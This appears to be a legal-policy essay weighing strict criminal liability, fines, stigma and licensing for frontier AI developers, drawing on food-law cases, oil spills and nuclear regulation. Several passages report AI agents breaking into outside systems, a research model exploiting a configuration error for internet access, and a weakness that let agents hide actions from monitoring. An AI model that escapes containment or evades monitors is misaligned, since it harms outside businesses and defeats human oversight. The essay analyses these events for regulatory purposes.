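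The simple version of the model assumes that only the business can reduce the risk. But website owners can also improve their own security, as Kwon told the Australian inquiry, and they may take less care if developers always pay. Shavell showed that when both sides affect the risk, none of the standard liability rules leads both to choose the right amount of activity. The model also works only if someone can trace and measure the loss, which is often impossible when victims don't know that an agent has been in their systems.

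Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep liability based on fault. According to thezvi, Amodei argued in his essay of 30 November that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not by itself protect them. This is stricter than letting developers rely on compliance as a defence, but outsiders would still bear the losses from accidents that happened despite reasonable care.

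### Why compensation and punishment differ

Tort law already uses some of Shavell's logic. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts consider how far reasonable care can reduce the risk when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and should carry strict liability. If an activity stays dangerous however careful the operator is, that is a reason to make the operator pay for the damage. In criminal law, the same fact counts against strict liability because a violation is then poor evidence that the operator was careless.

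Robert Cooter's "Prices and Sanctions" (1984) distinguishes prices, which let people do something if they pay for the harm, from sanctions, which penalise forbidden conduct. Cooter argued that lawmakers should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and sanctions when they know the right behaviour but can't easily measure the harm. Shavell's argument for strict liability is strongest when courts can't define due care, which is when Cooter would prefer a price. A conviction is a sanction, so the uncertainty that supports strict liability in tort is a reason not to use criminal law.

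Shavell's result also depends on the developer paying the amount of the loss, but criminal fines rarely match it. Suppose a fixed fine of $20 million replaced damages in the example. The developer would take no precautions, because doing nothing would cost an expected $2 million in fines, while basic containment would cost $2.8 million including expected fines. With a fine of $300 million, it would choose full isolation, at an expected cost of $11 million, and run only the first test. The modest penalties that make strict criminal liability easier to accept may therefore be too small to encourage care.

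A legislature could set the fine equal to the loss, or higher if many violations go undetected. The fine would then work much like a price, and it could apply even when no victim sues. But a regulator could impose the same amount as a civil penalty. Criminal liability would add a conviction, and Shavell's model gives no reason to convict a company that took the right precautions.

### The option of not going ahead

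A simpler answer to developers that say they don't know how to comply is that they can decline to train or release the model. If so, every violation is preventable, Jackson's assumption holds, and a company could rarely use the *Park* defence that it was powerless. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the security researcher Sean Heelan wrote that labs should guarantee not to interfere with other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the labs' problem. Florida's attorney general made a similar argument in September 2026 when he asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards.

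Developers have shown that they can hold back, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't say they have no choice but to proceed. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also kept many other workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic says it will delay its next model beyond January if its safeguards still aren't good enough.

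But a company has a reason to stop only if it knows, or should know, that it might break the rule. In October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. A developer that has looked hard for such weaknesses and found none will reasonably believe that it can go ahead. It would have to stop running capable agents to be certain of never breaking a rule against escapes. Acme could also have kept rats away from its food by closing its warehouses, but Burger did not need that argument, because grocers can keep food clean and stay in business.

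Slabe objects that convicting careful developers along with careless ones would deter work that society wants. He contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves one purpose, so deterring some of it does little harm. AI has many more uses, and a developer collects only part of their value. In the earlier example, the third test was worth $5 million to the developer and cost society $6 million. If it also gave other companies $4 million worth of knowledge about containing their own models, it would be worth running, but a developer that had to bear the full $6 million would drop it.

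The example is plausible, because many of the tests that went wrong in 2026 were meant to measure how dangerous the models were. A rule that deterred developers from running such tests would leave them knowing less about the models they sold. OpenAI avoided some of this loss during its August pause by moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses its most advanced new models for research into making the next generation more capable, but it will allow safety research in the meantime on models cleared for internal use. A criminal law could make similar distinctions, though companies would then have an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work.

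Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects more broadly that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that companies can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. Amodei is also objecting to a halt across the whole field. A criminal rule might only make a company wait until it had taken a particular precaution, and Anthropic is already waiting at least six weeks.

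The reply that developers can refrain is therefore much stronger for some rules than for others. If the law required them to cut off internet access during frontier training, a company could check whether it had done so and wait if it hadn't. Mistakes would still happen, as in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. But a misconfigured network is much like a hole in a warehouse wall, because engineers know how to check for the problem and can delay the work until they have.

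## Modest penalties and the stigma of conviction

Even engineers who know how to check a network will sometimes miss a bad setting. If missing one were a crime even without fault, courts would convict some companies that had taken every reasonable precaution. Justice Jackson argued in *Morissette* that such defendants suffer little, because penalties are commonly small and a conviction does no grave damage to reputation.

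A heavier penalty makes a mistaken conviction more harmful, even if mistakes are no more likely. Suppose a law without a fault requirement produces ten convictions, nine of careless companies and one of a careful company. If the penalty is a $1,000 fine, the state has wrongly taken $1,000, but it has also convicted nine careless companies, some of which would otherwise have escaped. If the penalty is a year in prison for the chief executive, an innocent person loses a year of her life, and the other nine convictions don't make up for that.

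### Sentences in the leading cases

The responsible corporate officer doctrine led to prison sentences for two egg producers in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter ran its operations. Officials traced a salmonella outbreak in 2010 to the company's farms, and government scientists estimated that contaminated eggs had made about 56,000 people ill that year. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible officers, but prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

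The appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that a public welfare offence need not require mens rea if the penalty is "relatively small", the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation and Congress intended the result. The three-month sentences met the first condition, since her court had already held that even a one-year maximum was small. The DeCosters' convictions met the second because a misdemeanour did not brand them as felons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (Rebensdorf, 2017) reports that the sentences surprised many people in the food industry, where executives rarely go to prison.

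Judge Arlen Beam pointed out in dissent that the penalties in *Dotterweich* and *Park* had been much lighter. The table compares the sentences he listed, and others, with the maximum the law allowed.

| Case | Maximum for each count | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *Balint* (1922) | 5 years and $2,000 | None yet; the appeal concerned the indictment |
| *Dotterweich* (1943) | 1 year and $1,000 | $500 on each of 3 counts, 60 days' probation |
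| *Greenbaum* (1943) | 1 year and $1,000 | 3 months in prison |
| *Freed* (1971) | 10 years and $10,000 | None yet; the appeal concerned the indictment |
| *Park* (1975) | 1 year and $1,000 | $50 on each of 5 counts |
| *DeCoster* (2016) | 1 year and $100,000 | 3 months in prison and $100,000 each |

The food and drug cases fit Jackson's description fairly well, although the judges in *Dotterweich* and *Park* could have imposed prison sentences. *Balint* and *Freed* don't fit it. *Freed* is easier to explain, because prosecutors still had to prove that the defendants knew they had grenades. In *Balint*, Taft ignored the penalty, which later courts have been less willing to do. In *Staples*, for example, the Supreme Court treated a ten-year maximum as a further reason to require knowledge.

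*DeCoster* is weak support for prison without fault, because the judges in the majority thought the DeCosters were at fault. Inspectors had found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. Tests had detected salmonella in the hens and barns since 2006, and employees had bribed a government inspector. Murphy concluded that father and son had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because of that negligence, and he read *Park* as requiring negligence whenever prosecutors charge an officer over a subordinate's violation. He also agreed with Beam that prison based only on a person's position would raise serious constitutional doubts. *Greenbaum* is better support, because the Third Circuit upheld a company president's sentence for shipping bad eggs and said that guilty knowledge did not matter.

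Congress has also added a fault requirement where a penalty was too heavy for strict liability. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act made selling parts of protected birds a felony punishable by two years in prison, and did not mention knowledge. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), a man had sold a necklace made of hawk and owl talons, and a federal appeal court held that the state could not constitutionally convict him of the felony without proving a guilty mind. Another appeal court disagreed in 1986. Congress settled the matter that year by adding the word "knowingly" to the felony but not to the misdemeanour.

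### Penalties in AI laws and bills

The penalties now in force for frontier developers are civil or administrative. The largest are in the European Union's AI Act, which lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. For a company with that turnover, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. But the Commission can impose the fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

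The American state laws cap penalties much lower and generally do not require proof of fault. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two bills in Congress would go further and use criminal law. Senators Hawley and Murphy announced one of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. It would punish developers that lack reasonable safeguards against hacking. It covers developers that merely "had reason to know" what their agents could do, so prosecutors could convict a company that did not know but should have, which is a form of negligence. Two days earlier, Hawley had described a narrower offence, covering companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes, according to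 MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill is more lenient towards businesses that use agents. MeriTalk reported at the time of the announcement that an operator would have to run an agent knowingly, and the agent would have to cause the damage recklessly. It is unclear what recklessness means for software, since in criminal law the word usually describes a person who is aware of a risk and takes it anyway.

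Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal.

The Sanders-Casar bill has the heavier penalties. People who violate it recklessly would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, cancelling the company's charter and permanently ending its business. According to Tom's Guide, violators could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation to the government. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it in November.

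Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They may mean the federal crime of helping a foreign terrorist power develop such weapons, which also carries a 20-year maximum. That crime requires wilful participation or knowing support, so the comparison supports a severe penalty for AI but not convicting people without proof of fault.

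Unless this Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

A narrower bill, the GUARD Act, has made more progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it in April, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. As introduced in 2025, the bill set fines of up to $100,000 per offence, but only for companies that knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it.

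All three bills therefore require some kind of fault for their criminal penalties. No court forced the sponsors to do this. They seem to have independently reached Sayre's view that no one should face prison or ruin without having done something wrong. A public welfare offence for AI would have to carry a much lighter penalty than those in these bills.

### What a small fine would deter

In "Crime and Punishment" (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. A fine deters a violation only if

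*pF > G*

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the offender gains.

Federal law caps a company's fine for the most serious class of misdemeanour at $200,000, or $500,000 if someone dies, unless a statute sets a higher figure. OpenAI takes in revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year, which amounts to $200,000 in about 90 seconds and $500,000 in less than four minutes.

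Those comparisons are striking but slightly misleading, because a company deciding whether to break a rule has to compare the fine with what it would gain, not with its revenue. If a developer saves $50,000 by skipping a network check, a $200,000 fine is a good deterrent as long as the chance of conviction is above 25 per cent. If skipping a test saves it two weeks, worth $100 million because a rival is about to release a similar model, the same fine would not deter it even if conviction were certain.

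Dropping the fault requirement is meant to raise *p*, and there is some reason to think *p* is now low. Legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors investigating the agents' break-ins would face an extremely high burden, because nobody appears to have designed the models to hack (Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that his agency would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. At the Senate hearing in September, Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that legal experts at an October panel also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something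 unlawful.

A conviction requires more than proof of what the company knew. Someone has to discover the violation, and a prosecutor has to bring the case and win it. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the chance of prosecution after discovery is 50 per cent, and the chance of winning is 30 per cent if the prosecutor must prove fault. The probability of conviction is then 3 per cent. If dropping the fault requirement raises the chance of winning to 90 per cent, the probability of conviction rises to only 9 per cent.

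With a fine of $200,000, dropping the fault requirement raises the expected penalty from $6,000 to $18,000, which would not deter even the company that skipped the $50,000 network check. A crime that required fault but allowed a fine of $2.1 billion, the European maximum for a company of OpenAI's reported size, would have an expected penalty of $63 million despite the lower chance of conviction. These probabilities are invented, but the result holds over a wide range. Dropping the fault requirement could at most make conviction certain once a case reached court, whereas a legislature can multiply the fine by thousands. If lawmakers have to give up large fines to drop the requirement, they will probably lose more deterrence than they gain.

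Daily fines can grow much larger than a one-time fine. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would set up federal testing in the Department of Energy and fine a developer $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced system without complying, or $365 million a year, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). But a company taking in about $190 million a day might still pay the fine for a few weeks if compliance meant withdrawing its best model.

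### Fines based on gain or loss

Federal law already allows fines above the fixed limits. If a crime brings someone a financial gain or causes another person a financial loss, a court can fine the offender up to twice the gross gain or loss, whichever is greater. Quality Egg's fine probably depended on this rule. Katten's *DeCoster Decision* puts the fine at $6.8 million, several times what the fixed limits would have allowed for the two felonies and one misdemeanour the company admitted.

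If a fine is twice the gain from an offence, the expected fine exceeds the gain only when the chance of conviction is above 50 per cent. At a 9 per cent chance of conviction, the fine would have to be more than 11 times the gain.

The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine, so prosecutors must prove the amount of the gain or loss beyond reasonable doubt. A judge can also refuse to base the fine on gain or loss if doing so would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

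Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, benefited from this difficulty after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors sought a fine of $562 million, twice what they said the company had gained by neglecting safety. They dropped that claim while the jury was deliberating in 2016. The jury convicted PG&E on six counts, but the judge could then fine it no more than $3 million.

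PG&E's gain was at least partly money it had not spent on pipelines. A frontier developer's gain would often be time, and a jury would have to put a value on, for example, a two-week lead over a rival. Outsiders' losses may be at least as hard to measure. A developer that runs a model without the required containment commits the conduct offence even if the model never escapes, but in that case it causes no loss. If the model does escape, the victims may not know what it did.

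### Large fines on large companies

If a legislature sets the penalty high enough to deter expensive violations, convicting a blameless company becomes a serious injustice, and the case for requiring proof of fault returns. But a penalty low enough to justify conviction without that proof may be one that companies treat as a business expense.

Part of this dilemma can disappear when the defendant is a rich company, because a fine can be small for the company and still larger than its gain. Suppose that a violation saves a developer $5 million and carries a 30 per cent chance of conviction. A fine of $20 million would deter it. That is about two and a half hours of OpenAI's reported revenue, or the equivalent of $14 for a person who earns $50,000 a year. Revenue is not profit, and a developer may be spending more than it earns, but such a fine would hardly be crushing. A company also can't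 go to prison, and its shareholders share the loss.

The same $20 million could ruin a small developer, so the fine would have to depend on the company's size, as the European one does. Scaling the fine also works only up to a point. To deter the developer that gains $100 million from two weeks' lead, a fine would have to exceed $333 million at the same chance of conviction, and $1.1 billion at 9 per cent. Few people would call those sums modest, whatever share of revenue they represent. Such fines could also put employees out of work, though they had even less to do with the violation than the company's managers did.

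### Stigma

Damage to reputation could make up for a small fine, since a company might fear a criminal record more than the money. "The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations" (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when news of environmental violations came out, the companies' share values fell by about as much as the fines and other legal costs, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Earlier work by Karpoff and Lott had found that companies accused of fraud lost far more than their legal penalties.

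Who was hurt probably explains the difference. Customers and investors stop trusting a company that cheats them, but pollution usually harms other people. The break-ins of 2026 also harmed outsiders, so a developer convicted of poor containment might lose few customers. Jackson's claim that stigma is slight could then be true of AI companies, but damage to their reputations would add little to the fine.

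When an offence doesn't require fault, a legislature also can't easily get the benefit of stigma without being unfair to careful developers. If the public assumes that a convicted company did wrong, a careful developer will lose reputation for wrongdoing it didn't commit. If people learn that courts convict careful companies too, they will take convictions less seriously, and a conviction will work much like a civil penalty.

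### Convicting executives

Imprisoning executives would avoid the problem that a company can pay a fine from revenue, and even a few months in prison would worry someone for whom a $100,000 fine was trivial. Fining executives is a much weaker deterrent. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. These conditions mostly limit repayment to blameless officers.

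The argument for a modest penalty fails most clearly when the penalty is prison. Two of the three judges in *DeCoster* had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer without personal fault, and the third relied on the DeCosters' negligence. An AI statute could also require negligence for a prison sentence, but then the crime would no longer be one without fault. Prosecutors would have to show that an executive should have known of the danger and did too little about it. OpenAI's ignored warnings suggest that they sometimes could.

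The law might also deter the wrong people. An executive in charge of containment would face prison if it failed, while a colleague who avoided safety work might not. Some able people would refuse the job, although others might accept it only if they had the power to stop a training run, which would be an improvement.

### Disqualification

A court or agency could instead bar a convicted person from the trade. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misdemeanour misbranding of the painkiller OxyContin, without admitting that they knew of the misbranding. The federal government then excluded them from its health programmes for 12 years. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeal court agreed that their offence could justify exclusion, but sent the case back because officials had not adequately explained why it should last so long.

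Exclusion for 12 years can end a career, so it is not a modest penalty, even when the conviction is for a misdemeanour. It is easier to justify as protection, on the ground that someone who can't keep a model contained should not be running one. A regulator can act on that judgement without a criminal conviction, by withdrawing a licence or ordering a company to replace a manager. The corporate death penalty in the Sanders-Casar bill is the equivalent of disqualification for companies. Because there are so few developers, a court would probably hesitate to impose it on one that had been careful.

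### Supervision by a court

A judge can put a convicted company on probation and require it to improve its controls, with an outside monitor to check that it does. This deals with the cause of the violation, and a careful company that had simply missed something would lose relatively little. But probation did not make PG&E safe, though it may have prevented some wildfires. The company spent five years on probation after its conviction, and the judge who supervised it reported in 2022 that it had started at least 31 wildfires in that time.

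A judge supervising a frontier developer would also need to know which controls to order, and experts often disagree about them. Courts can also order changes without convicting anyone. According to MeriTalk, the Hawley-Murphy bill would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop hacking offences by operators and developers. Florida has already asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. Supervision is therefore a good remedy but a weak reason to create a crime that doesn't require proof of fault.

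### Frequent enforcement

Small parking fines deter many drivers because wardens check often. Governments could likewise inspect the handful of frontier developers frequently. If inspections raised the chance of discovering a violation from 20 to 90 per cent, and the other figures in the earlier example stayed the same, the probability of conviction would rise from 9 to about 40 per cent. A $200,000 fine would then have an expected cost of $81,000, enough to make the $50,000 network check worthwhile.

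Frequent inspection could help only with rules that inspectors can check. They can see whether a training cluster is connected to the internet, but an escape may leave traces that even the developer doesn't notice for months. Inspection would also do little to offset the $100 million gain from an early release, unless prosecutors charged every unsafe run as a separate crime. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. If a faulty setting had affected only 1,000 of them, fines of up to $200,000 each could total $200 million, so a penalty that looked modest in the statute might be very heavy in practice.

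Another advantage of repeated inspections is that they make later violations less innocent. The food and drug statute applies this idea by punishing a first offence without intent with up to one year in prison and a second with up to three. An AI statute could start with a small fine for a missing precaution and reserve severe penalties for a company that knew about the problem and failed to fix it. By then, prosecutors could usually prove fault, since the first case would have given the company notice. But a regulator's letter can also give notice, as the FDA's letters did in *Park*, and it doesn't require a conviction.

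## Catastrophic harm compared with many small harms

Penalties that rise with each offence work only if the first offence does limited damage, as it usually did in the trades that produced public welfare offences. If a dealer's dirty milk made some customers ill, an inspector could take a sample, a court could fine the dealer, and the inspector could return the next month. A frontier model might cause a disaster so large that regulators and courts would have no second case in which to apply what they had learned.

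### Harms that inspectors can count

Lawmakers can learn from frequent injuries which practices are dangerous and whether the law is working. If a city doubles its fines and fewer milk samples fail, the fines have probably helped. If nothing changes, the city can try something else, and the mistake will have done relatively little harm.

Food and drug law has also had disasters. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved a medicine, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as an "elixir". The product killed more than 100 people. No federal law had required the company to test it for safety, so prosecutors charged the company with misbranding. An elixir is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. The deaths led Congress to go beyond fines and, in 1938, to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. Lawmakers therefore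 wanted a check before the harm even for a disaster on the scale of 100 deaths.

### The same expected harm in a rarer form

Suppose one product injures 100 people every year, while a frontier model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected number of victims is 100 a year in both cases, but all of the model's victims would die.

Over ten years the product will injure about 1,000 people. The chance that the model will harm nobody in that time is

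*(1 − 1/10,000)^10 ≈ 0.999*

or about 99.9 per cent. A crime that required an injury would apply to the first company again and again, and almost certainly never to the second.

A clean record also reveals very little about how dangerous the model is, as the same calculation shows for higher risks.

| Yearly chance of killing a million | Expected deaths a year | Chance of no disaster in ten years |
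|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 90.4% |

A developer running a hundred times the original risk would probably still have a perfect safety record after a decade, so its managers could not learn from experience that they were doing anything wrong. The maker of the ordinary product, by contrast, could see within a few years whether a new precaution had cut injuries from 100 to 80.

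The threat of punishment after a disaster would also do little to change the developer's behavior. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly risk of disaster, to 1 in 20,000. It would save an expected 50 lives a year at $1 million each, well below the more than $10 million a life at which American regulators commonly treat precautions as worthwhile. But it would lower the yearly chance of a conviction by only 1 in 20,000. Even if conviction were certain after a disaster, the penalty would have to exceed $1 trillion for the threat of punishment alone to make the precaution worth buying.

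The threat of prison doesn't solve the problem, because a chief executive who stays in the job for ten years would have a 99.9 per cent chance of never facing a charge. Some people do worry about very unlikely disasters, but for an executive who might die in this one, the risk of death is already a stronger reason to worry than the risk of prison.

### Punishing the danger

Lawmakers can avoid most of this difficulty by punishing the dangerous act. If a developer runs 50 hazardous tests a year and must isolate each one, an inspector has 50 chances to find a violation, whether or not anything escapes. Public welfare offences have always allowed this. Park's conviction, for example, did not depend on anyone falling ill.

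*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for developers covering "public harm and systemic risks". It examines who would be guilty if AI agents hired people through online labour platforms and used them to commit crimes. In 9 of its 20 combinations of scenario and party, the party would escape liability, although several of those parties are the AI agents themselves. This gap in liability is real, but an offence that applied only after a systemic disaster would hardly ever close it, so the offence would have to cover what developers do beforehand.

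The weakness of a conduct offence is that legislators have to choose which conduct to require or prohibit. A milk inspector could learn from experience that dirty churns made people ill, but nobody can learn from experience whether skipping a particular test raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If legislators required useless precautions, the law would still look successful during years without a disaster. Strict liability for the resulting harm, as in Shavell's model, leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, but it works only if the developer expects to pay the penalty.

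Lawmakers could partly address the rarity of catastrophes by targeting smaller failures. Models broke into outside systems several times in 2026, often enough for officials to count, and some imaginable catastrophes would have to begin with a break-in. An offence triggered by unauthorised entry would therefore cover events that are much more common than the disaster lawmakers fear. But the number of break-ins could mislead them about the risk of catastrophe, because a model that steals test answers may have little in common with one that disables a power grid, and a model that is better at hiding may produce fewer known incidents.

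Such an offence could also reduce the number of incidents reported to officials. Developers find many of these failures in their own records, and Google did not disclose its own until a newspaper asked. A company that expected to be convicted however careful it had been would have more reason not to disclose. American aviation faces the same problem with pilots, so since the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration has generally waived penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional violations through a confidential system, unless there was an accident or a crime. An AI offence without fault would probably need a similar waiver, which would exempt some of the cases the offence was meant to cover.

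### What severity does to the other premises

The prospect of catastrophe strengthens one part of the rationale, Taft's weighing of unfairness to innocent sellers against danger to innocent buyers. If the danger is a million deaths, occasionally fining a careful company seems a minor injustice.

Catastrophic harm undermines the premise that the penalty is modest. The public would see defendants convicted of causing a million deaths as killers, not as people responsible for a regulatory lapse, and a court would impose the heaviest sentence it could. *Morissette* already supports keeping the mental element in a crime so close to manslaughter. Even if a legislature clearly removed that element, the reasons for dispensing with fault would be weakest in the cases of greatest harm.

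A fine could not match the loss from a catastrophe. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, more than any AI developer is worth. Once a company's likely liability exceeds its assets, a larger disaster does not increase what it stands to lose. A disaster on that scale might also leave no court able to collect the fine.

Under a conduct offence, the penalty does not have to match the size of the danger. A company fined $200,000 for running a model without the required isolation has been convicted of missing a precaution, not of killing anyone. In practice, the danger may still push the penalty up. If voters believe that a missed precaution could have killed a million people, they will want more than a small fine, and newspapers will report the conviction in those terms. The Sanders-Casar bill, with its 20-year sentences, shows how quickly penalties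 grow once legislators have catastrophe in mind, although it does require recklessness.

A small fine for creating a grave danger makes sense only if something else is the main safeguard against disaster. This has been true in the oil and nuclear power industries.

### Oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean, killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted 87 days. Federal prosecutors brought charges after both disasters, and only some of the charges required proof of fault.

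| Charge | Fault required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discharging refuse into navigable water | None | Exxon's shipping subsidiary pleaded guilty |
| Killing migratory birds (misdemeanour) | None | Exxon, its subsidiary and BP pleaded guilty |
| Discharging oil (Clean Water Act misdemeanour) | Negligence | Exxon's subsidiary, BP and Transocean pleaded guilty |
| Causing deaths on a vessel | Negligence or similar misconduct | BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts |
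| Breaking port and tanker safety rules (felonies) | Wilful and knowing violation | Prosecutors dropped the charges against the Exxon companies |
| Obstructing Congress | Corrupt intent | BP pleaded guilty |

In *United States v. White Fuel Corp.* (1974), a federal appeal court held that taking due care is no defence under the Refuse Act of 1899. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act is a less certain example, because appeal courts disagree about whether it covers accidental deaths.

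These cases suggest that crimes without fault can carry large fines. Exxon and its subsidiary received a criminal fine of $150 million, although the court forgave $125 million of it because they had cooperated and paid for much of the clean-up. BP's criminal fine was $1.256 billion, including $100 million for the deaths of birds. Federal law allowed such sums because it permits fines of up to twice the loss.

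But the companies agreed to those fines in plea bargains, so no court had to decide whether a fine of $100 million was acceptable without proof of fault. Exxon's subsidiary and BP had also admitted negligence, so although the strict liability charges made the prosecutors' job easier, they were never the only basis for the punishment.

The charge over the 11 deaths is a closer precedent for a lethal AI accident than any offence in milk law. Congress created the charge in 1838, after a series of steamboat explosions, and it still carries up to ten years in prison. Ordinary carelessness is enough to convict, whereas manslaughter on land usually requires more serious fault. Alarmed by a deadly new technology, legislators made conviction easier but still required fault. The 1838 Act also required regular boiler inspections, which Congress strengthened in 1852, when it began licensing engineers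 and pilots.

Even with that lower standard, prosecutors found it hard to punish individuals for *Deepwater Horizon*. They charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but a judge threw out some of the counts and prosecutors dropped the rest. One supervisor pleaded guilty to the pollution misdemeanour and received probation, while a jury acquitted the other of the same charge. Nobody went to prison over the disaster.

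The laws that cover oil disasters also apply to thousands of small spills, so officials had decades of practice with leaking tanks and careless crews before they had to deal with a disaster. Regulators would have no such practice before an AI catastrophe. The government also tightened the rules on prevention after each of the two great oil spills. For example, it required tankers to have double hulls, which reduce the risk whether or not anyone is prosecuted.

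### Nuclear power

Nuclear power comes closer to the example of the rare catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core. Most such accidents, however, would kill far fewer than a million people. If grave danger alone justified crimes without fault, the law on running a reactor would be a natural place to find one.

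The main criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act require wilfulness. Section 222 provides up to ten years in prison for anyone who "willfully" operates a reactor without a licence. Section 223 provides up to two years for wilfully breaking the NRC's safety rules. Even when no injury results, it also covers employees of companies that build reactors or supply their parts if they knowingly and wilfully break a rule in a way that seriously weakens a basic component, or could have done so if undetected.

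Under section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator that breaks a rule or a condition of its licence, whatever the operator knew. The maximum civil penalty is now more than $300,000 a day for each violation. Even in the industry where an accident could do the most harm, Congress reserved criminal conviction for those with a guilty mind and used civil penalties for everyone else.

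It could do so because licensing and inspection prevent most of the harm. A company must show that a reactor's design is safe before operating it, NRC inspectors work full time at each plant, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. Operators must also report faults that hurt nobody.

Reports of component failures let engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can estimate this without ever seeing both fail, because single pumps fail often enough to count. Through inspection, the regulator regularly finds small failures, just as food inspectors regularly find bad milk.

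A near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio led to both a regulatory fine and criminal cases. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the coolant. Nobody was hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the operator $5.45 million, its largest penalty at the time. The criminal cases were about misleading the NRC, an offence that requires knowledge. The operator paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two former employees.

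However, a licence's effectiveness depends on the authority that enforces it, and inspection had not worked well in this case. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002, relying partly on the operator's misleading answers. Kierans and colleagues describe a worse case in Japan, where research on the period before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

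Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they study, because in both the damage could exceed any industry's ability to compensate victims. They point out that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, but that the cap does not limit the damage. They propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with a similar liability cap as an incentive to take part. Because the cap would also leave certified developers with less to lose from a disaster, the certification standards would have to be demanding.

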